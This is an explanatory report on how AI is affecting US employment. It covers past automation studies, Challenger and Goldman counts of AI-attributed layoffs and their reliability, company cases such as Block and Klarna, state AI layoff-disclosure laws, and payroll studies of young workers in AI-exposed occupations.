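Goldman Sachs studied Americans who had lost their jobs to technology since 1979. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that their real earnings grew more slowly afterwards than those of people who lost jobs for other reasons, and that they remained more likely to become unemployed again. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers had earnings losses about half as large as those of other workers displaced by technology. These results look bleaker than the Dutch ones partly because Goldman counted only people who had lost their jobs, while the Dutch average includes everyone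 who stayed.

Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei sees a similar pattern among people who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were roughly ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. However, these workers may not have lost their jobs to AI. A slump in technology hiring would also make it harder for programmers to find new jobs, whatever caused the layoffs.

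Lichtenberg compares these findings with official figures for all displaced workers who had held a full-time job for at least three years and then found another. About 49% of those who lost their jobs in 2023–2025 were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. The figures cover every kind of layoff, so the fall is evidence of a worse job market rather than of damage from AI in particular.

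### Did automation widen pay gaps?

Between 1980 and the late 2010s, real earnings fell by about 15% for American men who did not finish high school and rose substantially for people with postgraduate degrees. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for between 50% and 70% of the change in pay differences between groups of US workers since 1980.

To get this figure, they divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over. The estimate was high if many of the group's members had routine jobs in industries where automation had lowered labour's share of income. They compared these estimates with changes in each group's pay. Groups that had lost more of their tasks had fallen further behind in pay.

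One weakness of this evidence is that it relies on the labour share, which offshoring, weaker unions and greater market power can also lower. Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for several of these and also used direct measures of robots and software, but the effects of automation are hard to separate from those of other trends that affected the same workers in the same industries over the same decades.

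The estimate also doesn't measure inequality within each group, such as the gap between two machine operators of the same age and education. In Germany, robots had most of their effect within such groups, because some workers stayed at their plant while similar workers left. Dauth and colleagues found that the effects differed little between workers with and without higher education.

An apparent effect on pay can also come partly from differences between workers that existed before the machines arrived. In the Dutch robot study, wages fell by 5.4% after adoption in jobs that robots could do and rose by 3.4% in other jobs. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the changes were in the same direction but smaller, at −1% and +1.5%. Firms that went on to buy robots had already employed people with higher earning power in the jobs that robots could not do.

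### New kinds of work

These losses have to be weighed against the new kinds of work that appeared. David Autor and colleagues traced new job titles through decades of US census records and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. A list made in 1940 of the jobs that machines might take over would have left out the work most people did in 2018.

New work doesn't necessarily replace lost work one for one or go to the people who lost their jobs. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions, and some in low-paid personal services. A typist who lost a job in 1990 would have needed years of education to enter most of those professions. Autor and colleagues also found that automation reduced demand for labour more after 1980 than before, and that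 the boost to demand from technologies that create new work did not grow to match.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar turning point using a different method. World Economic Forum (2020) reports their estimates for industries that automated. Between 1947 and 1987, automation displaced about 17% of jobs in these industries, and new tasks brought back about 19%. Between 1987 and 2016, displacement was much the same at 16%, but new tasks brought back only 10%. By this account, the creation of new work slowed after 1987, while automation continued at about the same pace. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not count actual jobs but inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share, which have other causes too.

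### Do the losses come in recessions?

In the 2010s the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu pointed out that the United States had lost routine jobs, such as those of clerks and machine operators, almost entirely during recessions, and that since the 1980s these jobs had not come back afterwards. They argued that this explained "jobless recoveries", in which output grows again but employment does not.

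Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs repeated the exercise in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the share of Americans in routine jobs was stable in good times and fell in steps in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. A common explanation is that firms put off painful reorganisations while business is good and carry them out when falling sales force cost cuts anyway.

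Briggs also looked at 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, such as photo processors, typists and travel agents. *25% of Jobs Gone in Five Years* (Zhao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, reports that employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in the five years after the new technology arrived, and by nearly 60% for photo processors. Each percentage-point rise in national unemployment added another 4% to the loss. Goldman chose the occupations because technology had hit them hard, so the average is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

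In most of the 25 occupations, the decline came more from people leaving their jobs than from slower hiring. The annual separation rate rose in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. German manufacturers instead mostly kept their workers and hired fewer young people. The historical evidence therefore gives no firm rule for whether automation will first raise layoffs or reduce hiring.

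The timing of the losses is clearer than their cause. Many routine jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in every recession regardless of technology. That doesn't explain why the jobs stopped coming back, but automation is only one possible reason. Imports from China grew rapidly after the 2001 recession and could also have kept factory jobs from returning. Four recessions are also a small sample, and a pandemic caused the one in 2020.

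If technology causes jobless recoveries, they should also occur in other rich countries, which were automating the same kinds of work. Graetz and Michaels tested this using data on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries that relied heavily on routine work or were more exposed to robots. This is a serious objection to technology as a general explanation of jobless recoveries. It is compatible with the narrower claim that American firms, which can dismiss people more easily than most European ones, concentrate their automation layoffs in downturns.

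If that narrower claim is right, a low number of AI layoffs in a growing economy is little reassurance about the next recession. Workers laid off in a recession would also tend to lose more, since the earnings losses that Davis and von Wachter measured were twice as large when unemployment was high.

### How far the record applies to AI

Robots did manual work in factories and, as IZA notes, made up just over 2% of capital in the countries that Graetz and Michaels studied. AI can already do parts of many more jobs, most of them in offices. The most encouraging finding in the robot literature, that new jobs in Germany made up for factory losses, is therefore less reassuring for AI, because those new jobs were largely in business services. If AI reduces demand for labour in those services too, displaced workers will have to find work elsewhere.

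The effect on workers also depends on how fast a technology spreads. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe took 14 years to quadruple, which gave German plants time to retrain their staff and shrink by hiring fewer people. A technology that spread through offices in three or four years would give employers less time to do this.

It is also unclear which earlier technology AI most resembles. Dutch workers lost income when their firms invested in automation, but not when the firms invested in computers. An AI model that helps a claims clerk write letters may be like a computer, and one that settles claims by itself may be more like a warehouse robot. Many firms buy the same software for both purposes.

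Goldman's forecast that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers is based on the effects of past technologies. Each 1% rise in productivity from new technology displaced up to 0.6% of workers. Briggs expects AI to raise productivity by 15% eventually, and 15 × 0.6% gives 9%. By the same method, slower hiring would reduce employment by a further 3%. The method assumes that AI will displace as many workers for each unit of productivity gained as earlier technologies did. The ratio would be higher if AI took over many tasks while saving little on each, and lower if it mostly helped people do more.

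The 9% also covers everyone who would have to leave a job over the whole transition, including those who would soon find another, so it is not a forecast of unemployment. In the historical data, unemployment rose when technology raised productivity, but the increase faded after about two years.

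## How many layoffs have employers blamed on AI, and can the count be trusted?

Employers have so far blamed AI for far fewer layoffs than the 9% of US workers in Goldman's forecast. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs. US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to the Challenger figures in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). AI accounted for 21% of all the cuts they announced in 2026.

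### How Challenger counts

Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count does not independently measure what drove each cut. The futures exchange operator CME Group (2026) also advises caution about the totals, partly because they combine cuts planned for the near future with others planned for much later.

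Suppose the fictional insurance company from the start of this report announces in November 2026 that it will need ten fewer clerks by 2030 because of claims-processing software. The AI count for November rises by ten, even if nobody leaves that year and all ten clerks eventually retire. If the company dismisses the clerks at once but calls the move a restructuring, the total rises by ten but the AI count doesn't change. If it says nothing and leaves ten posts empty as people quit, neither figure changes.

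### The figures since 2023

Challenger first recorded AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023. By the end of November 2026, employers had cited AI for 214,218 cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report. About two thirds of those cuts were in 2026.

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
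| March 2026 | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August and September 2026 | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The March figures appear in a news item on Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025), a page the site keeps updating. The August and September figures come from subtracting the other months from Challenger's running totals.

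The monthly count of job cuts blamed on AI fell by 97% between May and October, although AI did not become less capable, and then rose more than sixteenfold in November. Swings this large suggest that the count depends heavily on when a few large companies announce their plans. March, May and November together account for more than half of the AI-attributed cuts in 2026. In December 2025, employers blamed AI for only 142 cuts, a figure derived by subtraction from the annual total. A record month or a very quiet one is weak evidence about the trend.

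The increase over the whole year is harder to dismiss, though AI's share of announced cuts exaggerates it. Cuts blamed on AI rose by 160%, but their share of the total more than quadrupled because other cuts halved at the same time, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts blamed on AI would have been 12% of the total instead of 21%.

Lower government cuts account for more than half of the 41% fall in total cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that government cuts fell 92%, to 23,794. That implies roughly 300,000 a year earlier, when the federal government was cutting staff on an unusual scale. Announced cuts outside government fell by a little under a quarter.

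Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, more than any other industry, but by November they were no longer the main employers citing AI. They announced only 6,949 cuts in November for all reasons combined, so at least two thirds of the month's AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said insurers and makers of consumer products were connecting AI and automation to long-term plans for how they work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

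Employers blamed market and economic conditions for a third of November's job cuts, more than they blamed on AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Economic conditions had already overtaken AI in the year-to-date count by October.

### Goldman's count

Goldman Sachs's figure of 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs covers May 2023 to October 2026. Like Challenger, Goldman counts only cuts for which the company named AI as a reason. Challenger's total through October was about 193,000, or 7% lower. For October alone, the two counts were close, at about 1,200 and 1,265.

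The two figures cover largely the same announcements, so adding them would count most of the cuts twice. Their agreement is also weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because both counts would include cuts that a company blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

Neither figure estimates AI's net effect on employment. Goldman's estimate of that, the drag of 11,000 jobs a month mentioned earlier, comes from a separate model. It happens to be close to the monthly average of AI-attributed cuts in 2026, but it is meant to include posts that employers never filled, while the layoff count leaves out hiring.

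### AI-attributed cuts compared with all layoffs

The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI over eleven months average about 12,900 a month. The official survey of employers recorded 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026 (webindia123, *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October*, 2026). The monthly average for AI-attributed cuts is equal to about 0.8% of October's total. Even the record 38,579 cuts in May equal only 2.4% of that total.

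These percentages give a sense of scale, but they don't estimate AI's true share of layoffs. The official survey counts people who left a payroll during the month, whereas Challenger counts planned cuts. Some of those cuts will never count as official layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) classifies early retirements as "other separations" and voluntary departures for better jobs as quits.

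The official category is also too broad for this comparison because it includes firings for cause and the end of seasonal jobs. If we arbitrarily assume that these made up a third of the 1.6 million, AI-attributed cuts would equal 1.2% of the rest.

More seriously, Challenger counts only announced cuts. These averaged about 63,000 a month in 2026, equal to only 4% of the layoffs in the official survey. Most employers don't announce layoffs publicly, especially when they let only a few people go at a time. A small accountancy firm that replaces two bookkeepers with software will not appear in Challenger's report.

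The 21% share can't be assumed to hold for unannounced layoffs. If it did, AI would be causing about 330,000 of them a month. Total layoffs and discharges were 324,000 lower in October 2026 than a year earlier, so layoffs for all other reasons would have had to fall by far more than 324,000 to produce that drop. AI's share is also probably higher in Challenger's count than among employers in general, because large companies make most of the announcements and are the most likely to use AI.

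Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, describes the October layoff rate of 1% of employment as close to a historic low. This is good evidence against a general wave of layoffs, but weaker evidence about AI, because layoffs caused by AI could rise while other layoffs fall. Several studies also look for AI's main effect in hiring instead of layoffs.

The official and private figures can also move in opposite directions within an industry. Layoffs and discharges in the information sector, which includes software publishers, telephone companies and film studios, rose by 25,000 in October, a large increase for a sector that had 70,000 separations of every kind in July. But employers blamed AI for fewer cuts in October than in any other month of the year. Some people whose employers announced cuts in spring or summer may not have left until the autumn. The layoffs may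 also have had nothing to do with AI, or employers may have chosen not to mention it.

### Five companies

The public statements of individual companies show how many different situations the phrase "AI layoffs" covers.

Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers, said in November 2026 that it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, with automation doing more of the work. Challenger's November report does not break down its AI figure by company, but this plan probably accounts for much of it. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, recorded 15,790 cuts, compared with 1,380 a year earlier.

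If that inference is right, much of November's increase consists of jobs that will disappear over four years. Cutting 12,000 posts by the end of 2030 would average about 250 a month, and the company could make some of those cuts through retirements. Product supply also includes factories and warehouses, so part of this automation may resemble the industrial robots of earlier decades more than chatbots.

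**Block**, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, leaving just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the business was doing well and that AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do the work. Block's share price rose more than 20% in after-hours trading.

Block had also grown from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 three years later, and Dorsey acknowledged that it had over-hired during the pandemic. After the cuts it would still be about 50% larger than in 2019. Either a correction for over-hiring or extensive automation could have led to the same announcement. Block's later headcount alone won't show which explanation is right, since the company would be expected to stay smaller in either case.

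Atlassian, an Australian software company, announced about 1,600 job cuts in March 2026, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said the savings would help pay for investment in AI and in sales to large businesses. He also said AI was changing the skills and the number of people the company needed. The first reason would apply even if AI could not do the work of the employees who lost their jobs.

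**Amazon** gave conflicting accounts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that generative AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, it told staff that AI was a transformative technology that required a leaner organisation. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really about AI, at least for now, but about company culture and too many layers of management. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026. A count based on employers' stated reasons could include or exclude these cuts, depending on which of Amazon's statements it used.

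Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

Klarna's workforce still fell overall, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 2,900 in autumn 2025. The company attributed most of the fall to people leaving without being replaced. A similar decline at an American company would have added few people to Challenger's count, even though Klarna is one of the clearer cases of a company using AI to operate with a smaller staff.

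Klarna's experience also suggests that employers' claims about AI are better judged by what happens after the cuts than by the announcement. A company that handles as much work as before with fewer people, at the same quality and without moving the work to contractors, has good grounds for crediting its software. If it has to rehire for the same tasks, it probably overestimated what the software could do. It is too early to tell for most of the cuts announced in 2026.

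### Reasons to exaggerate AI's role

Critics call it "AI washing" when companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. The most obvious motive is to please investors. A company that cuts jobs because its sales are weak can avoid admitting this by crediting AI and presenting the cuts as evidence of efficiency. The rise in Block's share price shows how investors can reward such an announcement, although they might have welcomed the lower wage bill whatever the explanation.

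Executives can also blame AI for job cuts to avoid admitting earlier mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) reported that US employers announced 153,074 cuts in October 2025, the most for that month since 2003. In the article, Andy Challenger said that some industries were correcting after the pandemic hiring boom, and he named AI as another factor. Technology companies expanded quickly during the pandemic and adopted AI early, so both explanations apply to many of the same employers.

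Employers may also be cutting jobs to pay for AI, even where AI isn't taking over the work. Andy Challenger said in April 2026 that the money for the roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the roles themselves. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. Some have paid for part of this by cutting staff.

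It would be unfair to call such a company dishonest for citing AI, since the employee might have kept the job if AI did not exist. But no machine has taken over the work, so this is not the displacement effect described in the task model. The remaining employees have to absorb the work, or the company has to stop doing it. If the investment returns less than expected, the company may have to hire again. Layoff counts combine these cuts with those in which software now does the job.

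Some employers may also be cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do. An executive who believes that next year's software will write most of the company's code may lay off programmers now. The executive would be sincere in blaming AI, but the layoffs wouldn't be evidence that the software can do the work.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a mass scale. The same article suggests checking whether an employer can name the work that AI is changing. If the employer cannot, its plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting. The test is also useful to outsiders, although a detailed plan may still turn out to be wrong.

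### Reasons to keep quiet about it

Employers also have reasons to avoid blaming AI. Telling staff that software has replaced their colleagues may make them less willing to help introduce more of it, and may anger customers, unions and politicians. An employer can instead describe the same cuts as a restructuring. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) lists 128,255 cuts under restructuring in the first eleven months of 2025, more than twice as many as under AI. If a tenth of those restructuring cuts were due to AI, counting them would raise the AI total for the period by 23%.

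The count also misses companies that shrink without announcing it, by leaving posts empty, offering early retirement or no longer advertising for junior staff. It can also miss job losses at outside contractors. If a bank replaces a call-centre contractor with a chatbot, the bank has not dismissed any of its own employees, and the call centre may attribute any layoffs to the loss of a client.

No one has a reliable estimate of how much these errors offset one another. Employers who exaggerate AI's role inflate the count, but those who stay silent about it leave out an unknown number of layoffs, so the true total could be higher than the reported one even if many of the reported cases are false. The figure of 142,393 is best treated as a record of what employers have said in public. It is good evidence that many more employers were willing to blame AI in 2026 than in 2025, but much weaker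 evidence of how many people AI has put out of work.

### What employers have to disclose

Several US states have tried to get better information by adding questions about AI to layoff notices. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require larger employers to send these notices to workers and officials before a mass layoff.

In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over the next year or so, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Giella repeated in December 2026 that no notice in the first year had cited AI.

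If one company in twenty had named AI or some other automation, there would have been about eight such notices. There were none, even though employers across the country publicly blamed AI for tens of thousands of cuts in the same period. This could mean that the public claims are inflated and that companies are more careful when they fill in a government form. But the form is also flawed. New York did not amend the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The form doesn't define the technology it asks about, and companies may be unsure whether AI has to be the only cause or just one of several.

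The result is therefore weak evidence that AI caused no mass layoffs in New York, and better evidence that employers give different reasons to different audiences. Layoffs too small to require a notice would not appear, whatever their cause.

California has gone further and changed its law with Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that employers will have to disclose more information when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state's Employment Development Department will publish a summary of these cases every quarter and study how AI affects hiring.

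Reports differ on when the new rules begin. According to a fiscal analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026), an earlier version of the bill was to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the department was concerned about changing its computer systems in time. Giella gives July 2027 as the date for the enacted law. Either way, there are no California figures yet.

The enacted law is weaker than the original proposal. *SB 951* (2026), by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes a version that would have required 90 days' notice and prohibited employers from discharging the affected workers during that time. That version would also have required employers to notify officials when technology disrupted their hiring. The final law keeps California's existing 60-day notice period, size thresholds and penalties. It does not require a separate notice about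 hiring, so officials will still find it hard to detect an employer that cuts its workforce by recruiting fewer people.

Since October 2026, Connecticut law has also required employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

New York's legislature passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, during its 2026 session. On 27 August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Each year, the act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, if they do business in New York, to tell the state how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, how many jobs it had created and how many vacant posts they had decided not to refill because of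 it.

The questions about new jobs and unfilled posts would address two of the largest gaps in the layoff counts. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend reporting to the whole country by requiring businesses and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI. Senators Mark Warner (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced it in 2025, and a version followed in the House in June 2026.

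Even a complete set of such reports would depend on employers' judgement of which job cuts happened "because of AI". If a company loses a major client, buys new software and cuts fifty jobs in the same quarter, its managers may not know how many of those jobs they would have kept without the software.

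## Has employment fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI?

Payroll records and household surveys count people with jobs, so they don't depend on employers' explanations of job cuts. The US totals show a weak labour market but little sign of an effect from AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports a net loss of 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Government statisticians also lowered their estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) had first put October's gain at 165,000.

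The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, but only because people left the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, thinks employers are running out of people to hire. But hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, which doesn't fit well with a shortage of workers.

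The industries that lost the most jobs in November don't suggest that AI was the cause either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, and most of the work in both is physical or face-to-face. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, partly because of investment in AI.

But totals like these could easily hide a modest effect. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, charts monthly changes in 2026 ranging from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March. Goldman's estimated drag of 11,000 jobs a month would not be visible among swings of that size. Comparisons between exposed and unexposed occupations are more likely to reveal it.

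### How exposure scores work

The most widely used exposure score comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They took the tasks in each occupation from O*NET, a US government database. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. In the version that most employment studies use, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks. A claims clerk with ten tasks, of which four scored 1, four scored 0.5 and two scored 0, would have an exposure score of 0.6.

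Other scores use different evidence. The Anthropic Economic Index counts how often people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for each occupation's tasks. A score by Edward Felten and two colleagues dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure score and divide them into five groups, or quintiles. In the payroll data discussed below, each quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, but the number of workers varies. In November 2022, the most exposed quintile had 38.3% of the workers and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

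Most of the dispute over these studies is about whether employment in exposed and unexposed occupations would have moved together without AI.

### Unemployment in exposed and unexposed occupations

In the official household survey, unemployment has not risen faster in exposed occupations. SIEPR updated an analysis by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, which measures exposure with the Felten score, and found that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and 0.85 points in the least exposed. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who work for Anthropic, found a similar result in March 2026. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that employment trends in highly exposed occupations had stayed fairly stable.

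These results are good evidence against large job losses across exposed occupations, but weaker evidence about people starting their careers. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't belong to any exposure group. Someone who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a barista counts as employed in an occupation with low exposure. The survey is also too small to follow young workers in particular occupations.

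### The ADP payroll study

The best-known study of payroll records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three Stanford researchers. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The researchers first published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026.

The main sample contains only firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so ADP gaining or losing clients cannot change the employment figures. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. A second sample goes back to January 2018 and allows a check of trends before ChatGPT. About 30% of job titles were missing, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's records in other months.

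The sample showed no widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The result for young workers was very different. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. From these two figures comes the study's headline number:

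- Employment in exposed occupations, relative to November 2022: 1 − 0.11 = 0.89
- Employment in less exposed occupations, relative to November 2022: 1 + 0.10 = 1.10
- Ratio: 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, or 19% below parity

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young workers in other occupations. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%.

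Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would have gone into exposed jobs go into other jobs instead. The counts become 90 and 110, a ratio of 0.82. The same method would give a gap of 18%, although just as many young people have work.

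Something like this may explain part of the real figure. Exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of employment among 22-to-25-year-olds, so an 11% decline in those occupations reduced the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations made up for most of that, and the group's total fell by only 1.9%, though employment grew in every older age group. The young group made up only 7.4% of employment in ADP's data in November 2022, so its decline in exposed occupations equals roughly 0.5% of all jobs in the sample. The payroll data can therefore show a large gap for young workers and no visible effect on total employment.

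The gap has widened from 15% in the data up to July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%.

Employment trends differ sharply between occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results every month, reports large declines in employment among young software developers and customer service representatives, while employment of older workers in both occupations grew. Employment of young home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, has risen. Young women have fared worse than young men, mainly because more of them work in exposed occupations.

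### Less hiring, not more separations

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. Their separation rate fell after 2022, by at least as much as it did for young workers in less exposed occupations. But their hiring rate fell further than the other group's, opening a gap between the two.

A company's workforce can shrink without dismissals, even when fewer people leave than before, if it cuts hiring enough. For example, a company with 100 junior programmers might lose 30 and hire 30 each year. If 25 later leave in a year and it hires only 15, it ends that year with 90. German factories adjusted to robots in much the same way.

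Weak hiring hurts young workers in general, whatever its cause. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which firms hire and dismiss few people. Most people in their forties already have a job and can stay in it, while new graduates depend on vacancies. This can explain why young people have done worse than older ones since 2023, but not, by itself, why those in exposed occupations have done worse than other young people.

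There is some evidence of layoffs too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Benjamin Hyman and others of unemployment insurance claims in California, which found suggestive signs that college-educated workers in exposed occupations were losing their jobs at higher rates. California has an unusually large technology industry, so the two results may both be correct.

### Automation, experience and pay

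If AI is responsible, the decline should be largest in occupations where people use it to replace work. To test this, the Stanford researchers used the Anthropic index, which sorts conversations with Claude into "automative" ones, where the user hands over a task, and "augmentative" ones, where the user works through it with Claude.

They compared occupations on three measures at once: how much people used Claude for the occupation's tasks, how much of that use was automative, and how much was augmentative. Among workers aged 22 to 25, only the automative share had a clear link with falling employment. Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower when that share was one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations vary) higher. The link weakened steadily with age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, more augmentative use was associated with employment growth 2.4 points higher.

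Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern. But it is still a comparison between occupations, and work that people readily hand over to a chatbot may have other things in common, such as being easier to send abroad.

The researchers suggest that AI is better at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, so the data can't distinguish this explanation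 from one based on education.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries followed similar trends at every level of exposure, and starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. This may be because employers are slow to change pay scales, or because AI takes over expert tasks in some jobs and routine ones in others, with opposite effects on wages. The figures exclude bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in software and finance, so they could miss some of the change in pay.

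### Did the decline begin too early?

The timing of the fall in hiring is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined more than 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released that November. They argue that hiring fell because of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises, which began in March 2022 and were the fastest in forty years. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but the posting data can be judged independently of who employs them.

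Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this, companies would have had to reorganise their work around an unreliable chatbot within about six months of its release. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large companies did not go on sale until August 2023. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

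Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem for the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires and dismisses nobody. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

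The Stanford researchers have answered both points. Using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they found that occupations exposed to AI are less sensitive on average, largely because high rates hurt industries such as construction. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the estimated decline for young workers. On ageing, they found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the normal pace of hiring differs less between exposed and unexposed occupations.

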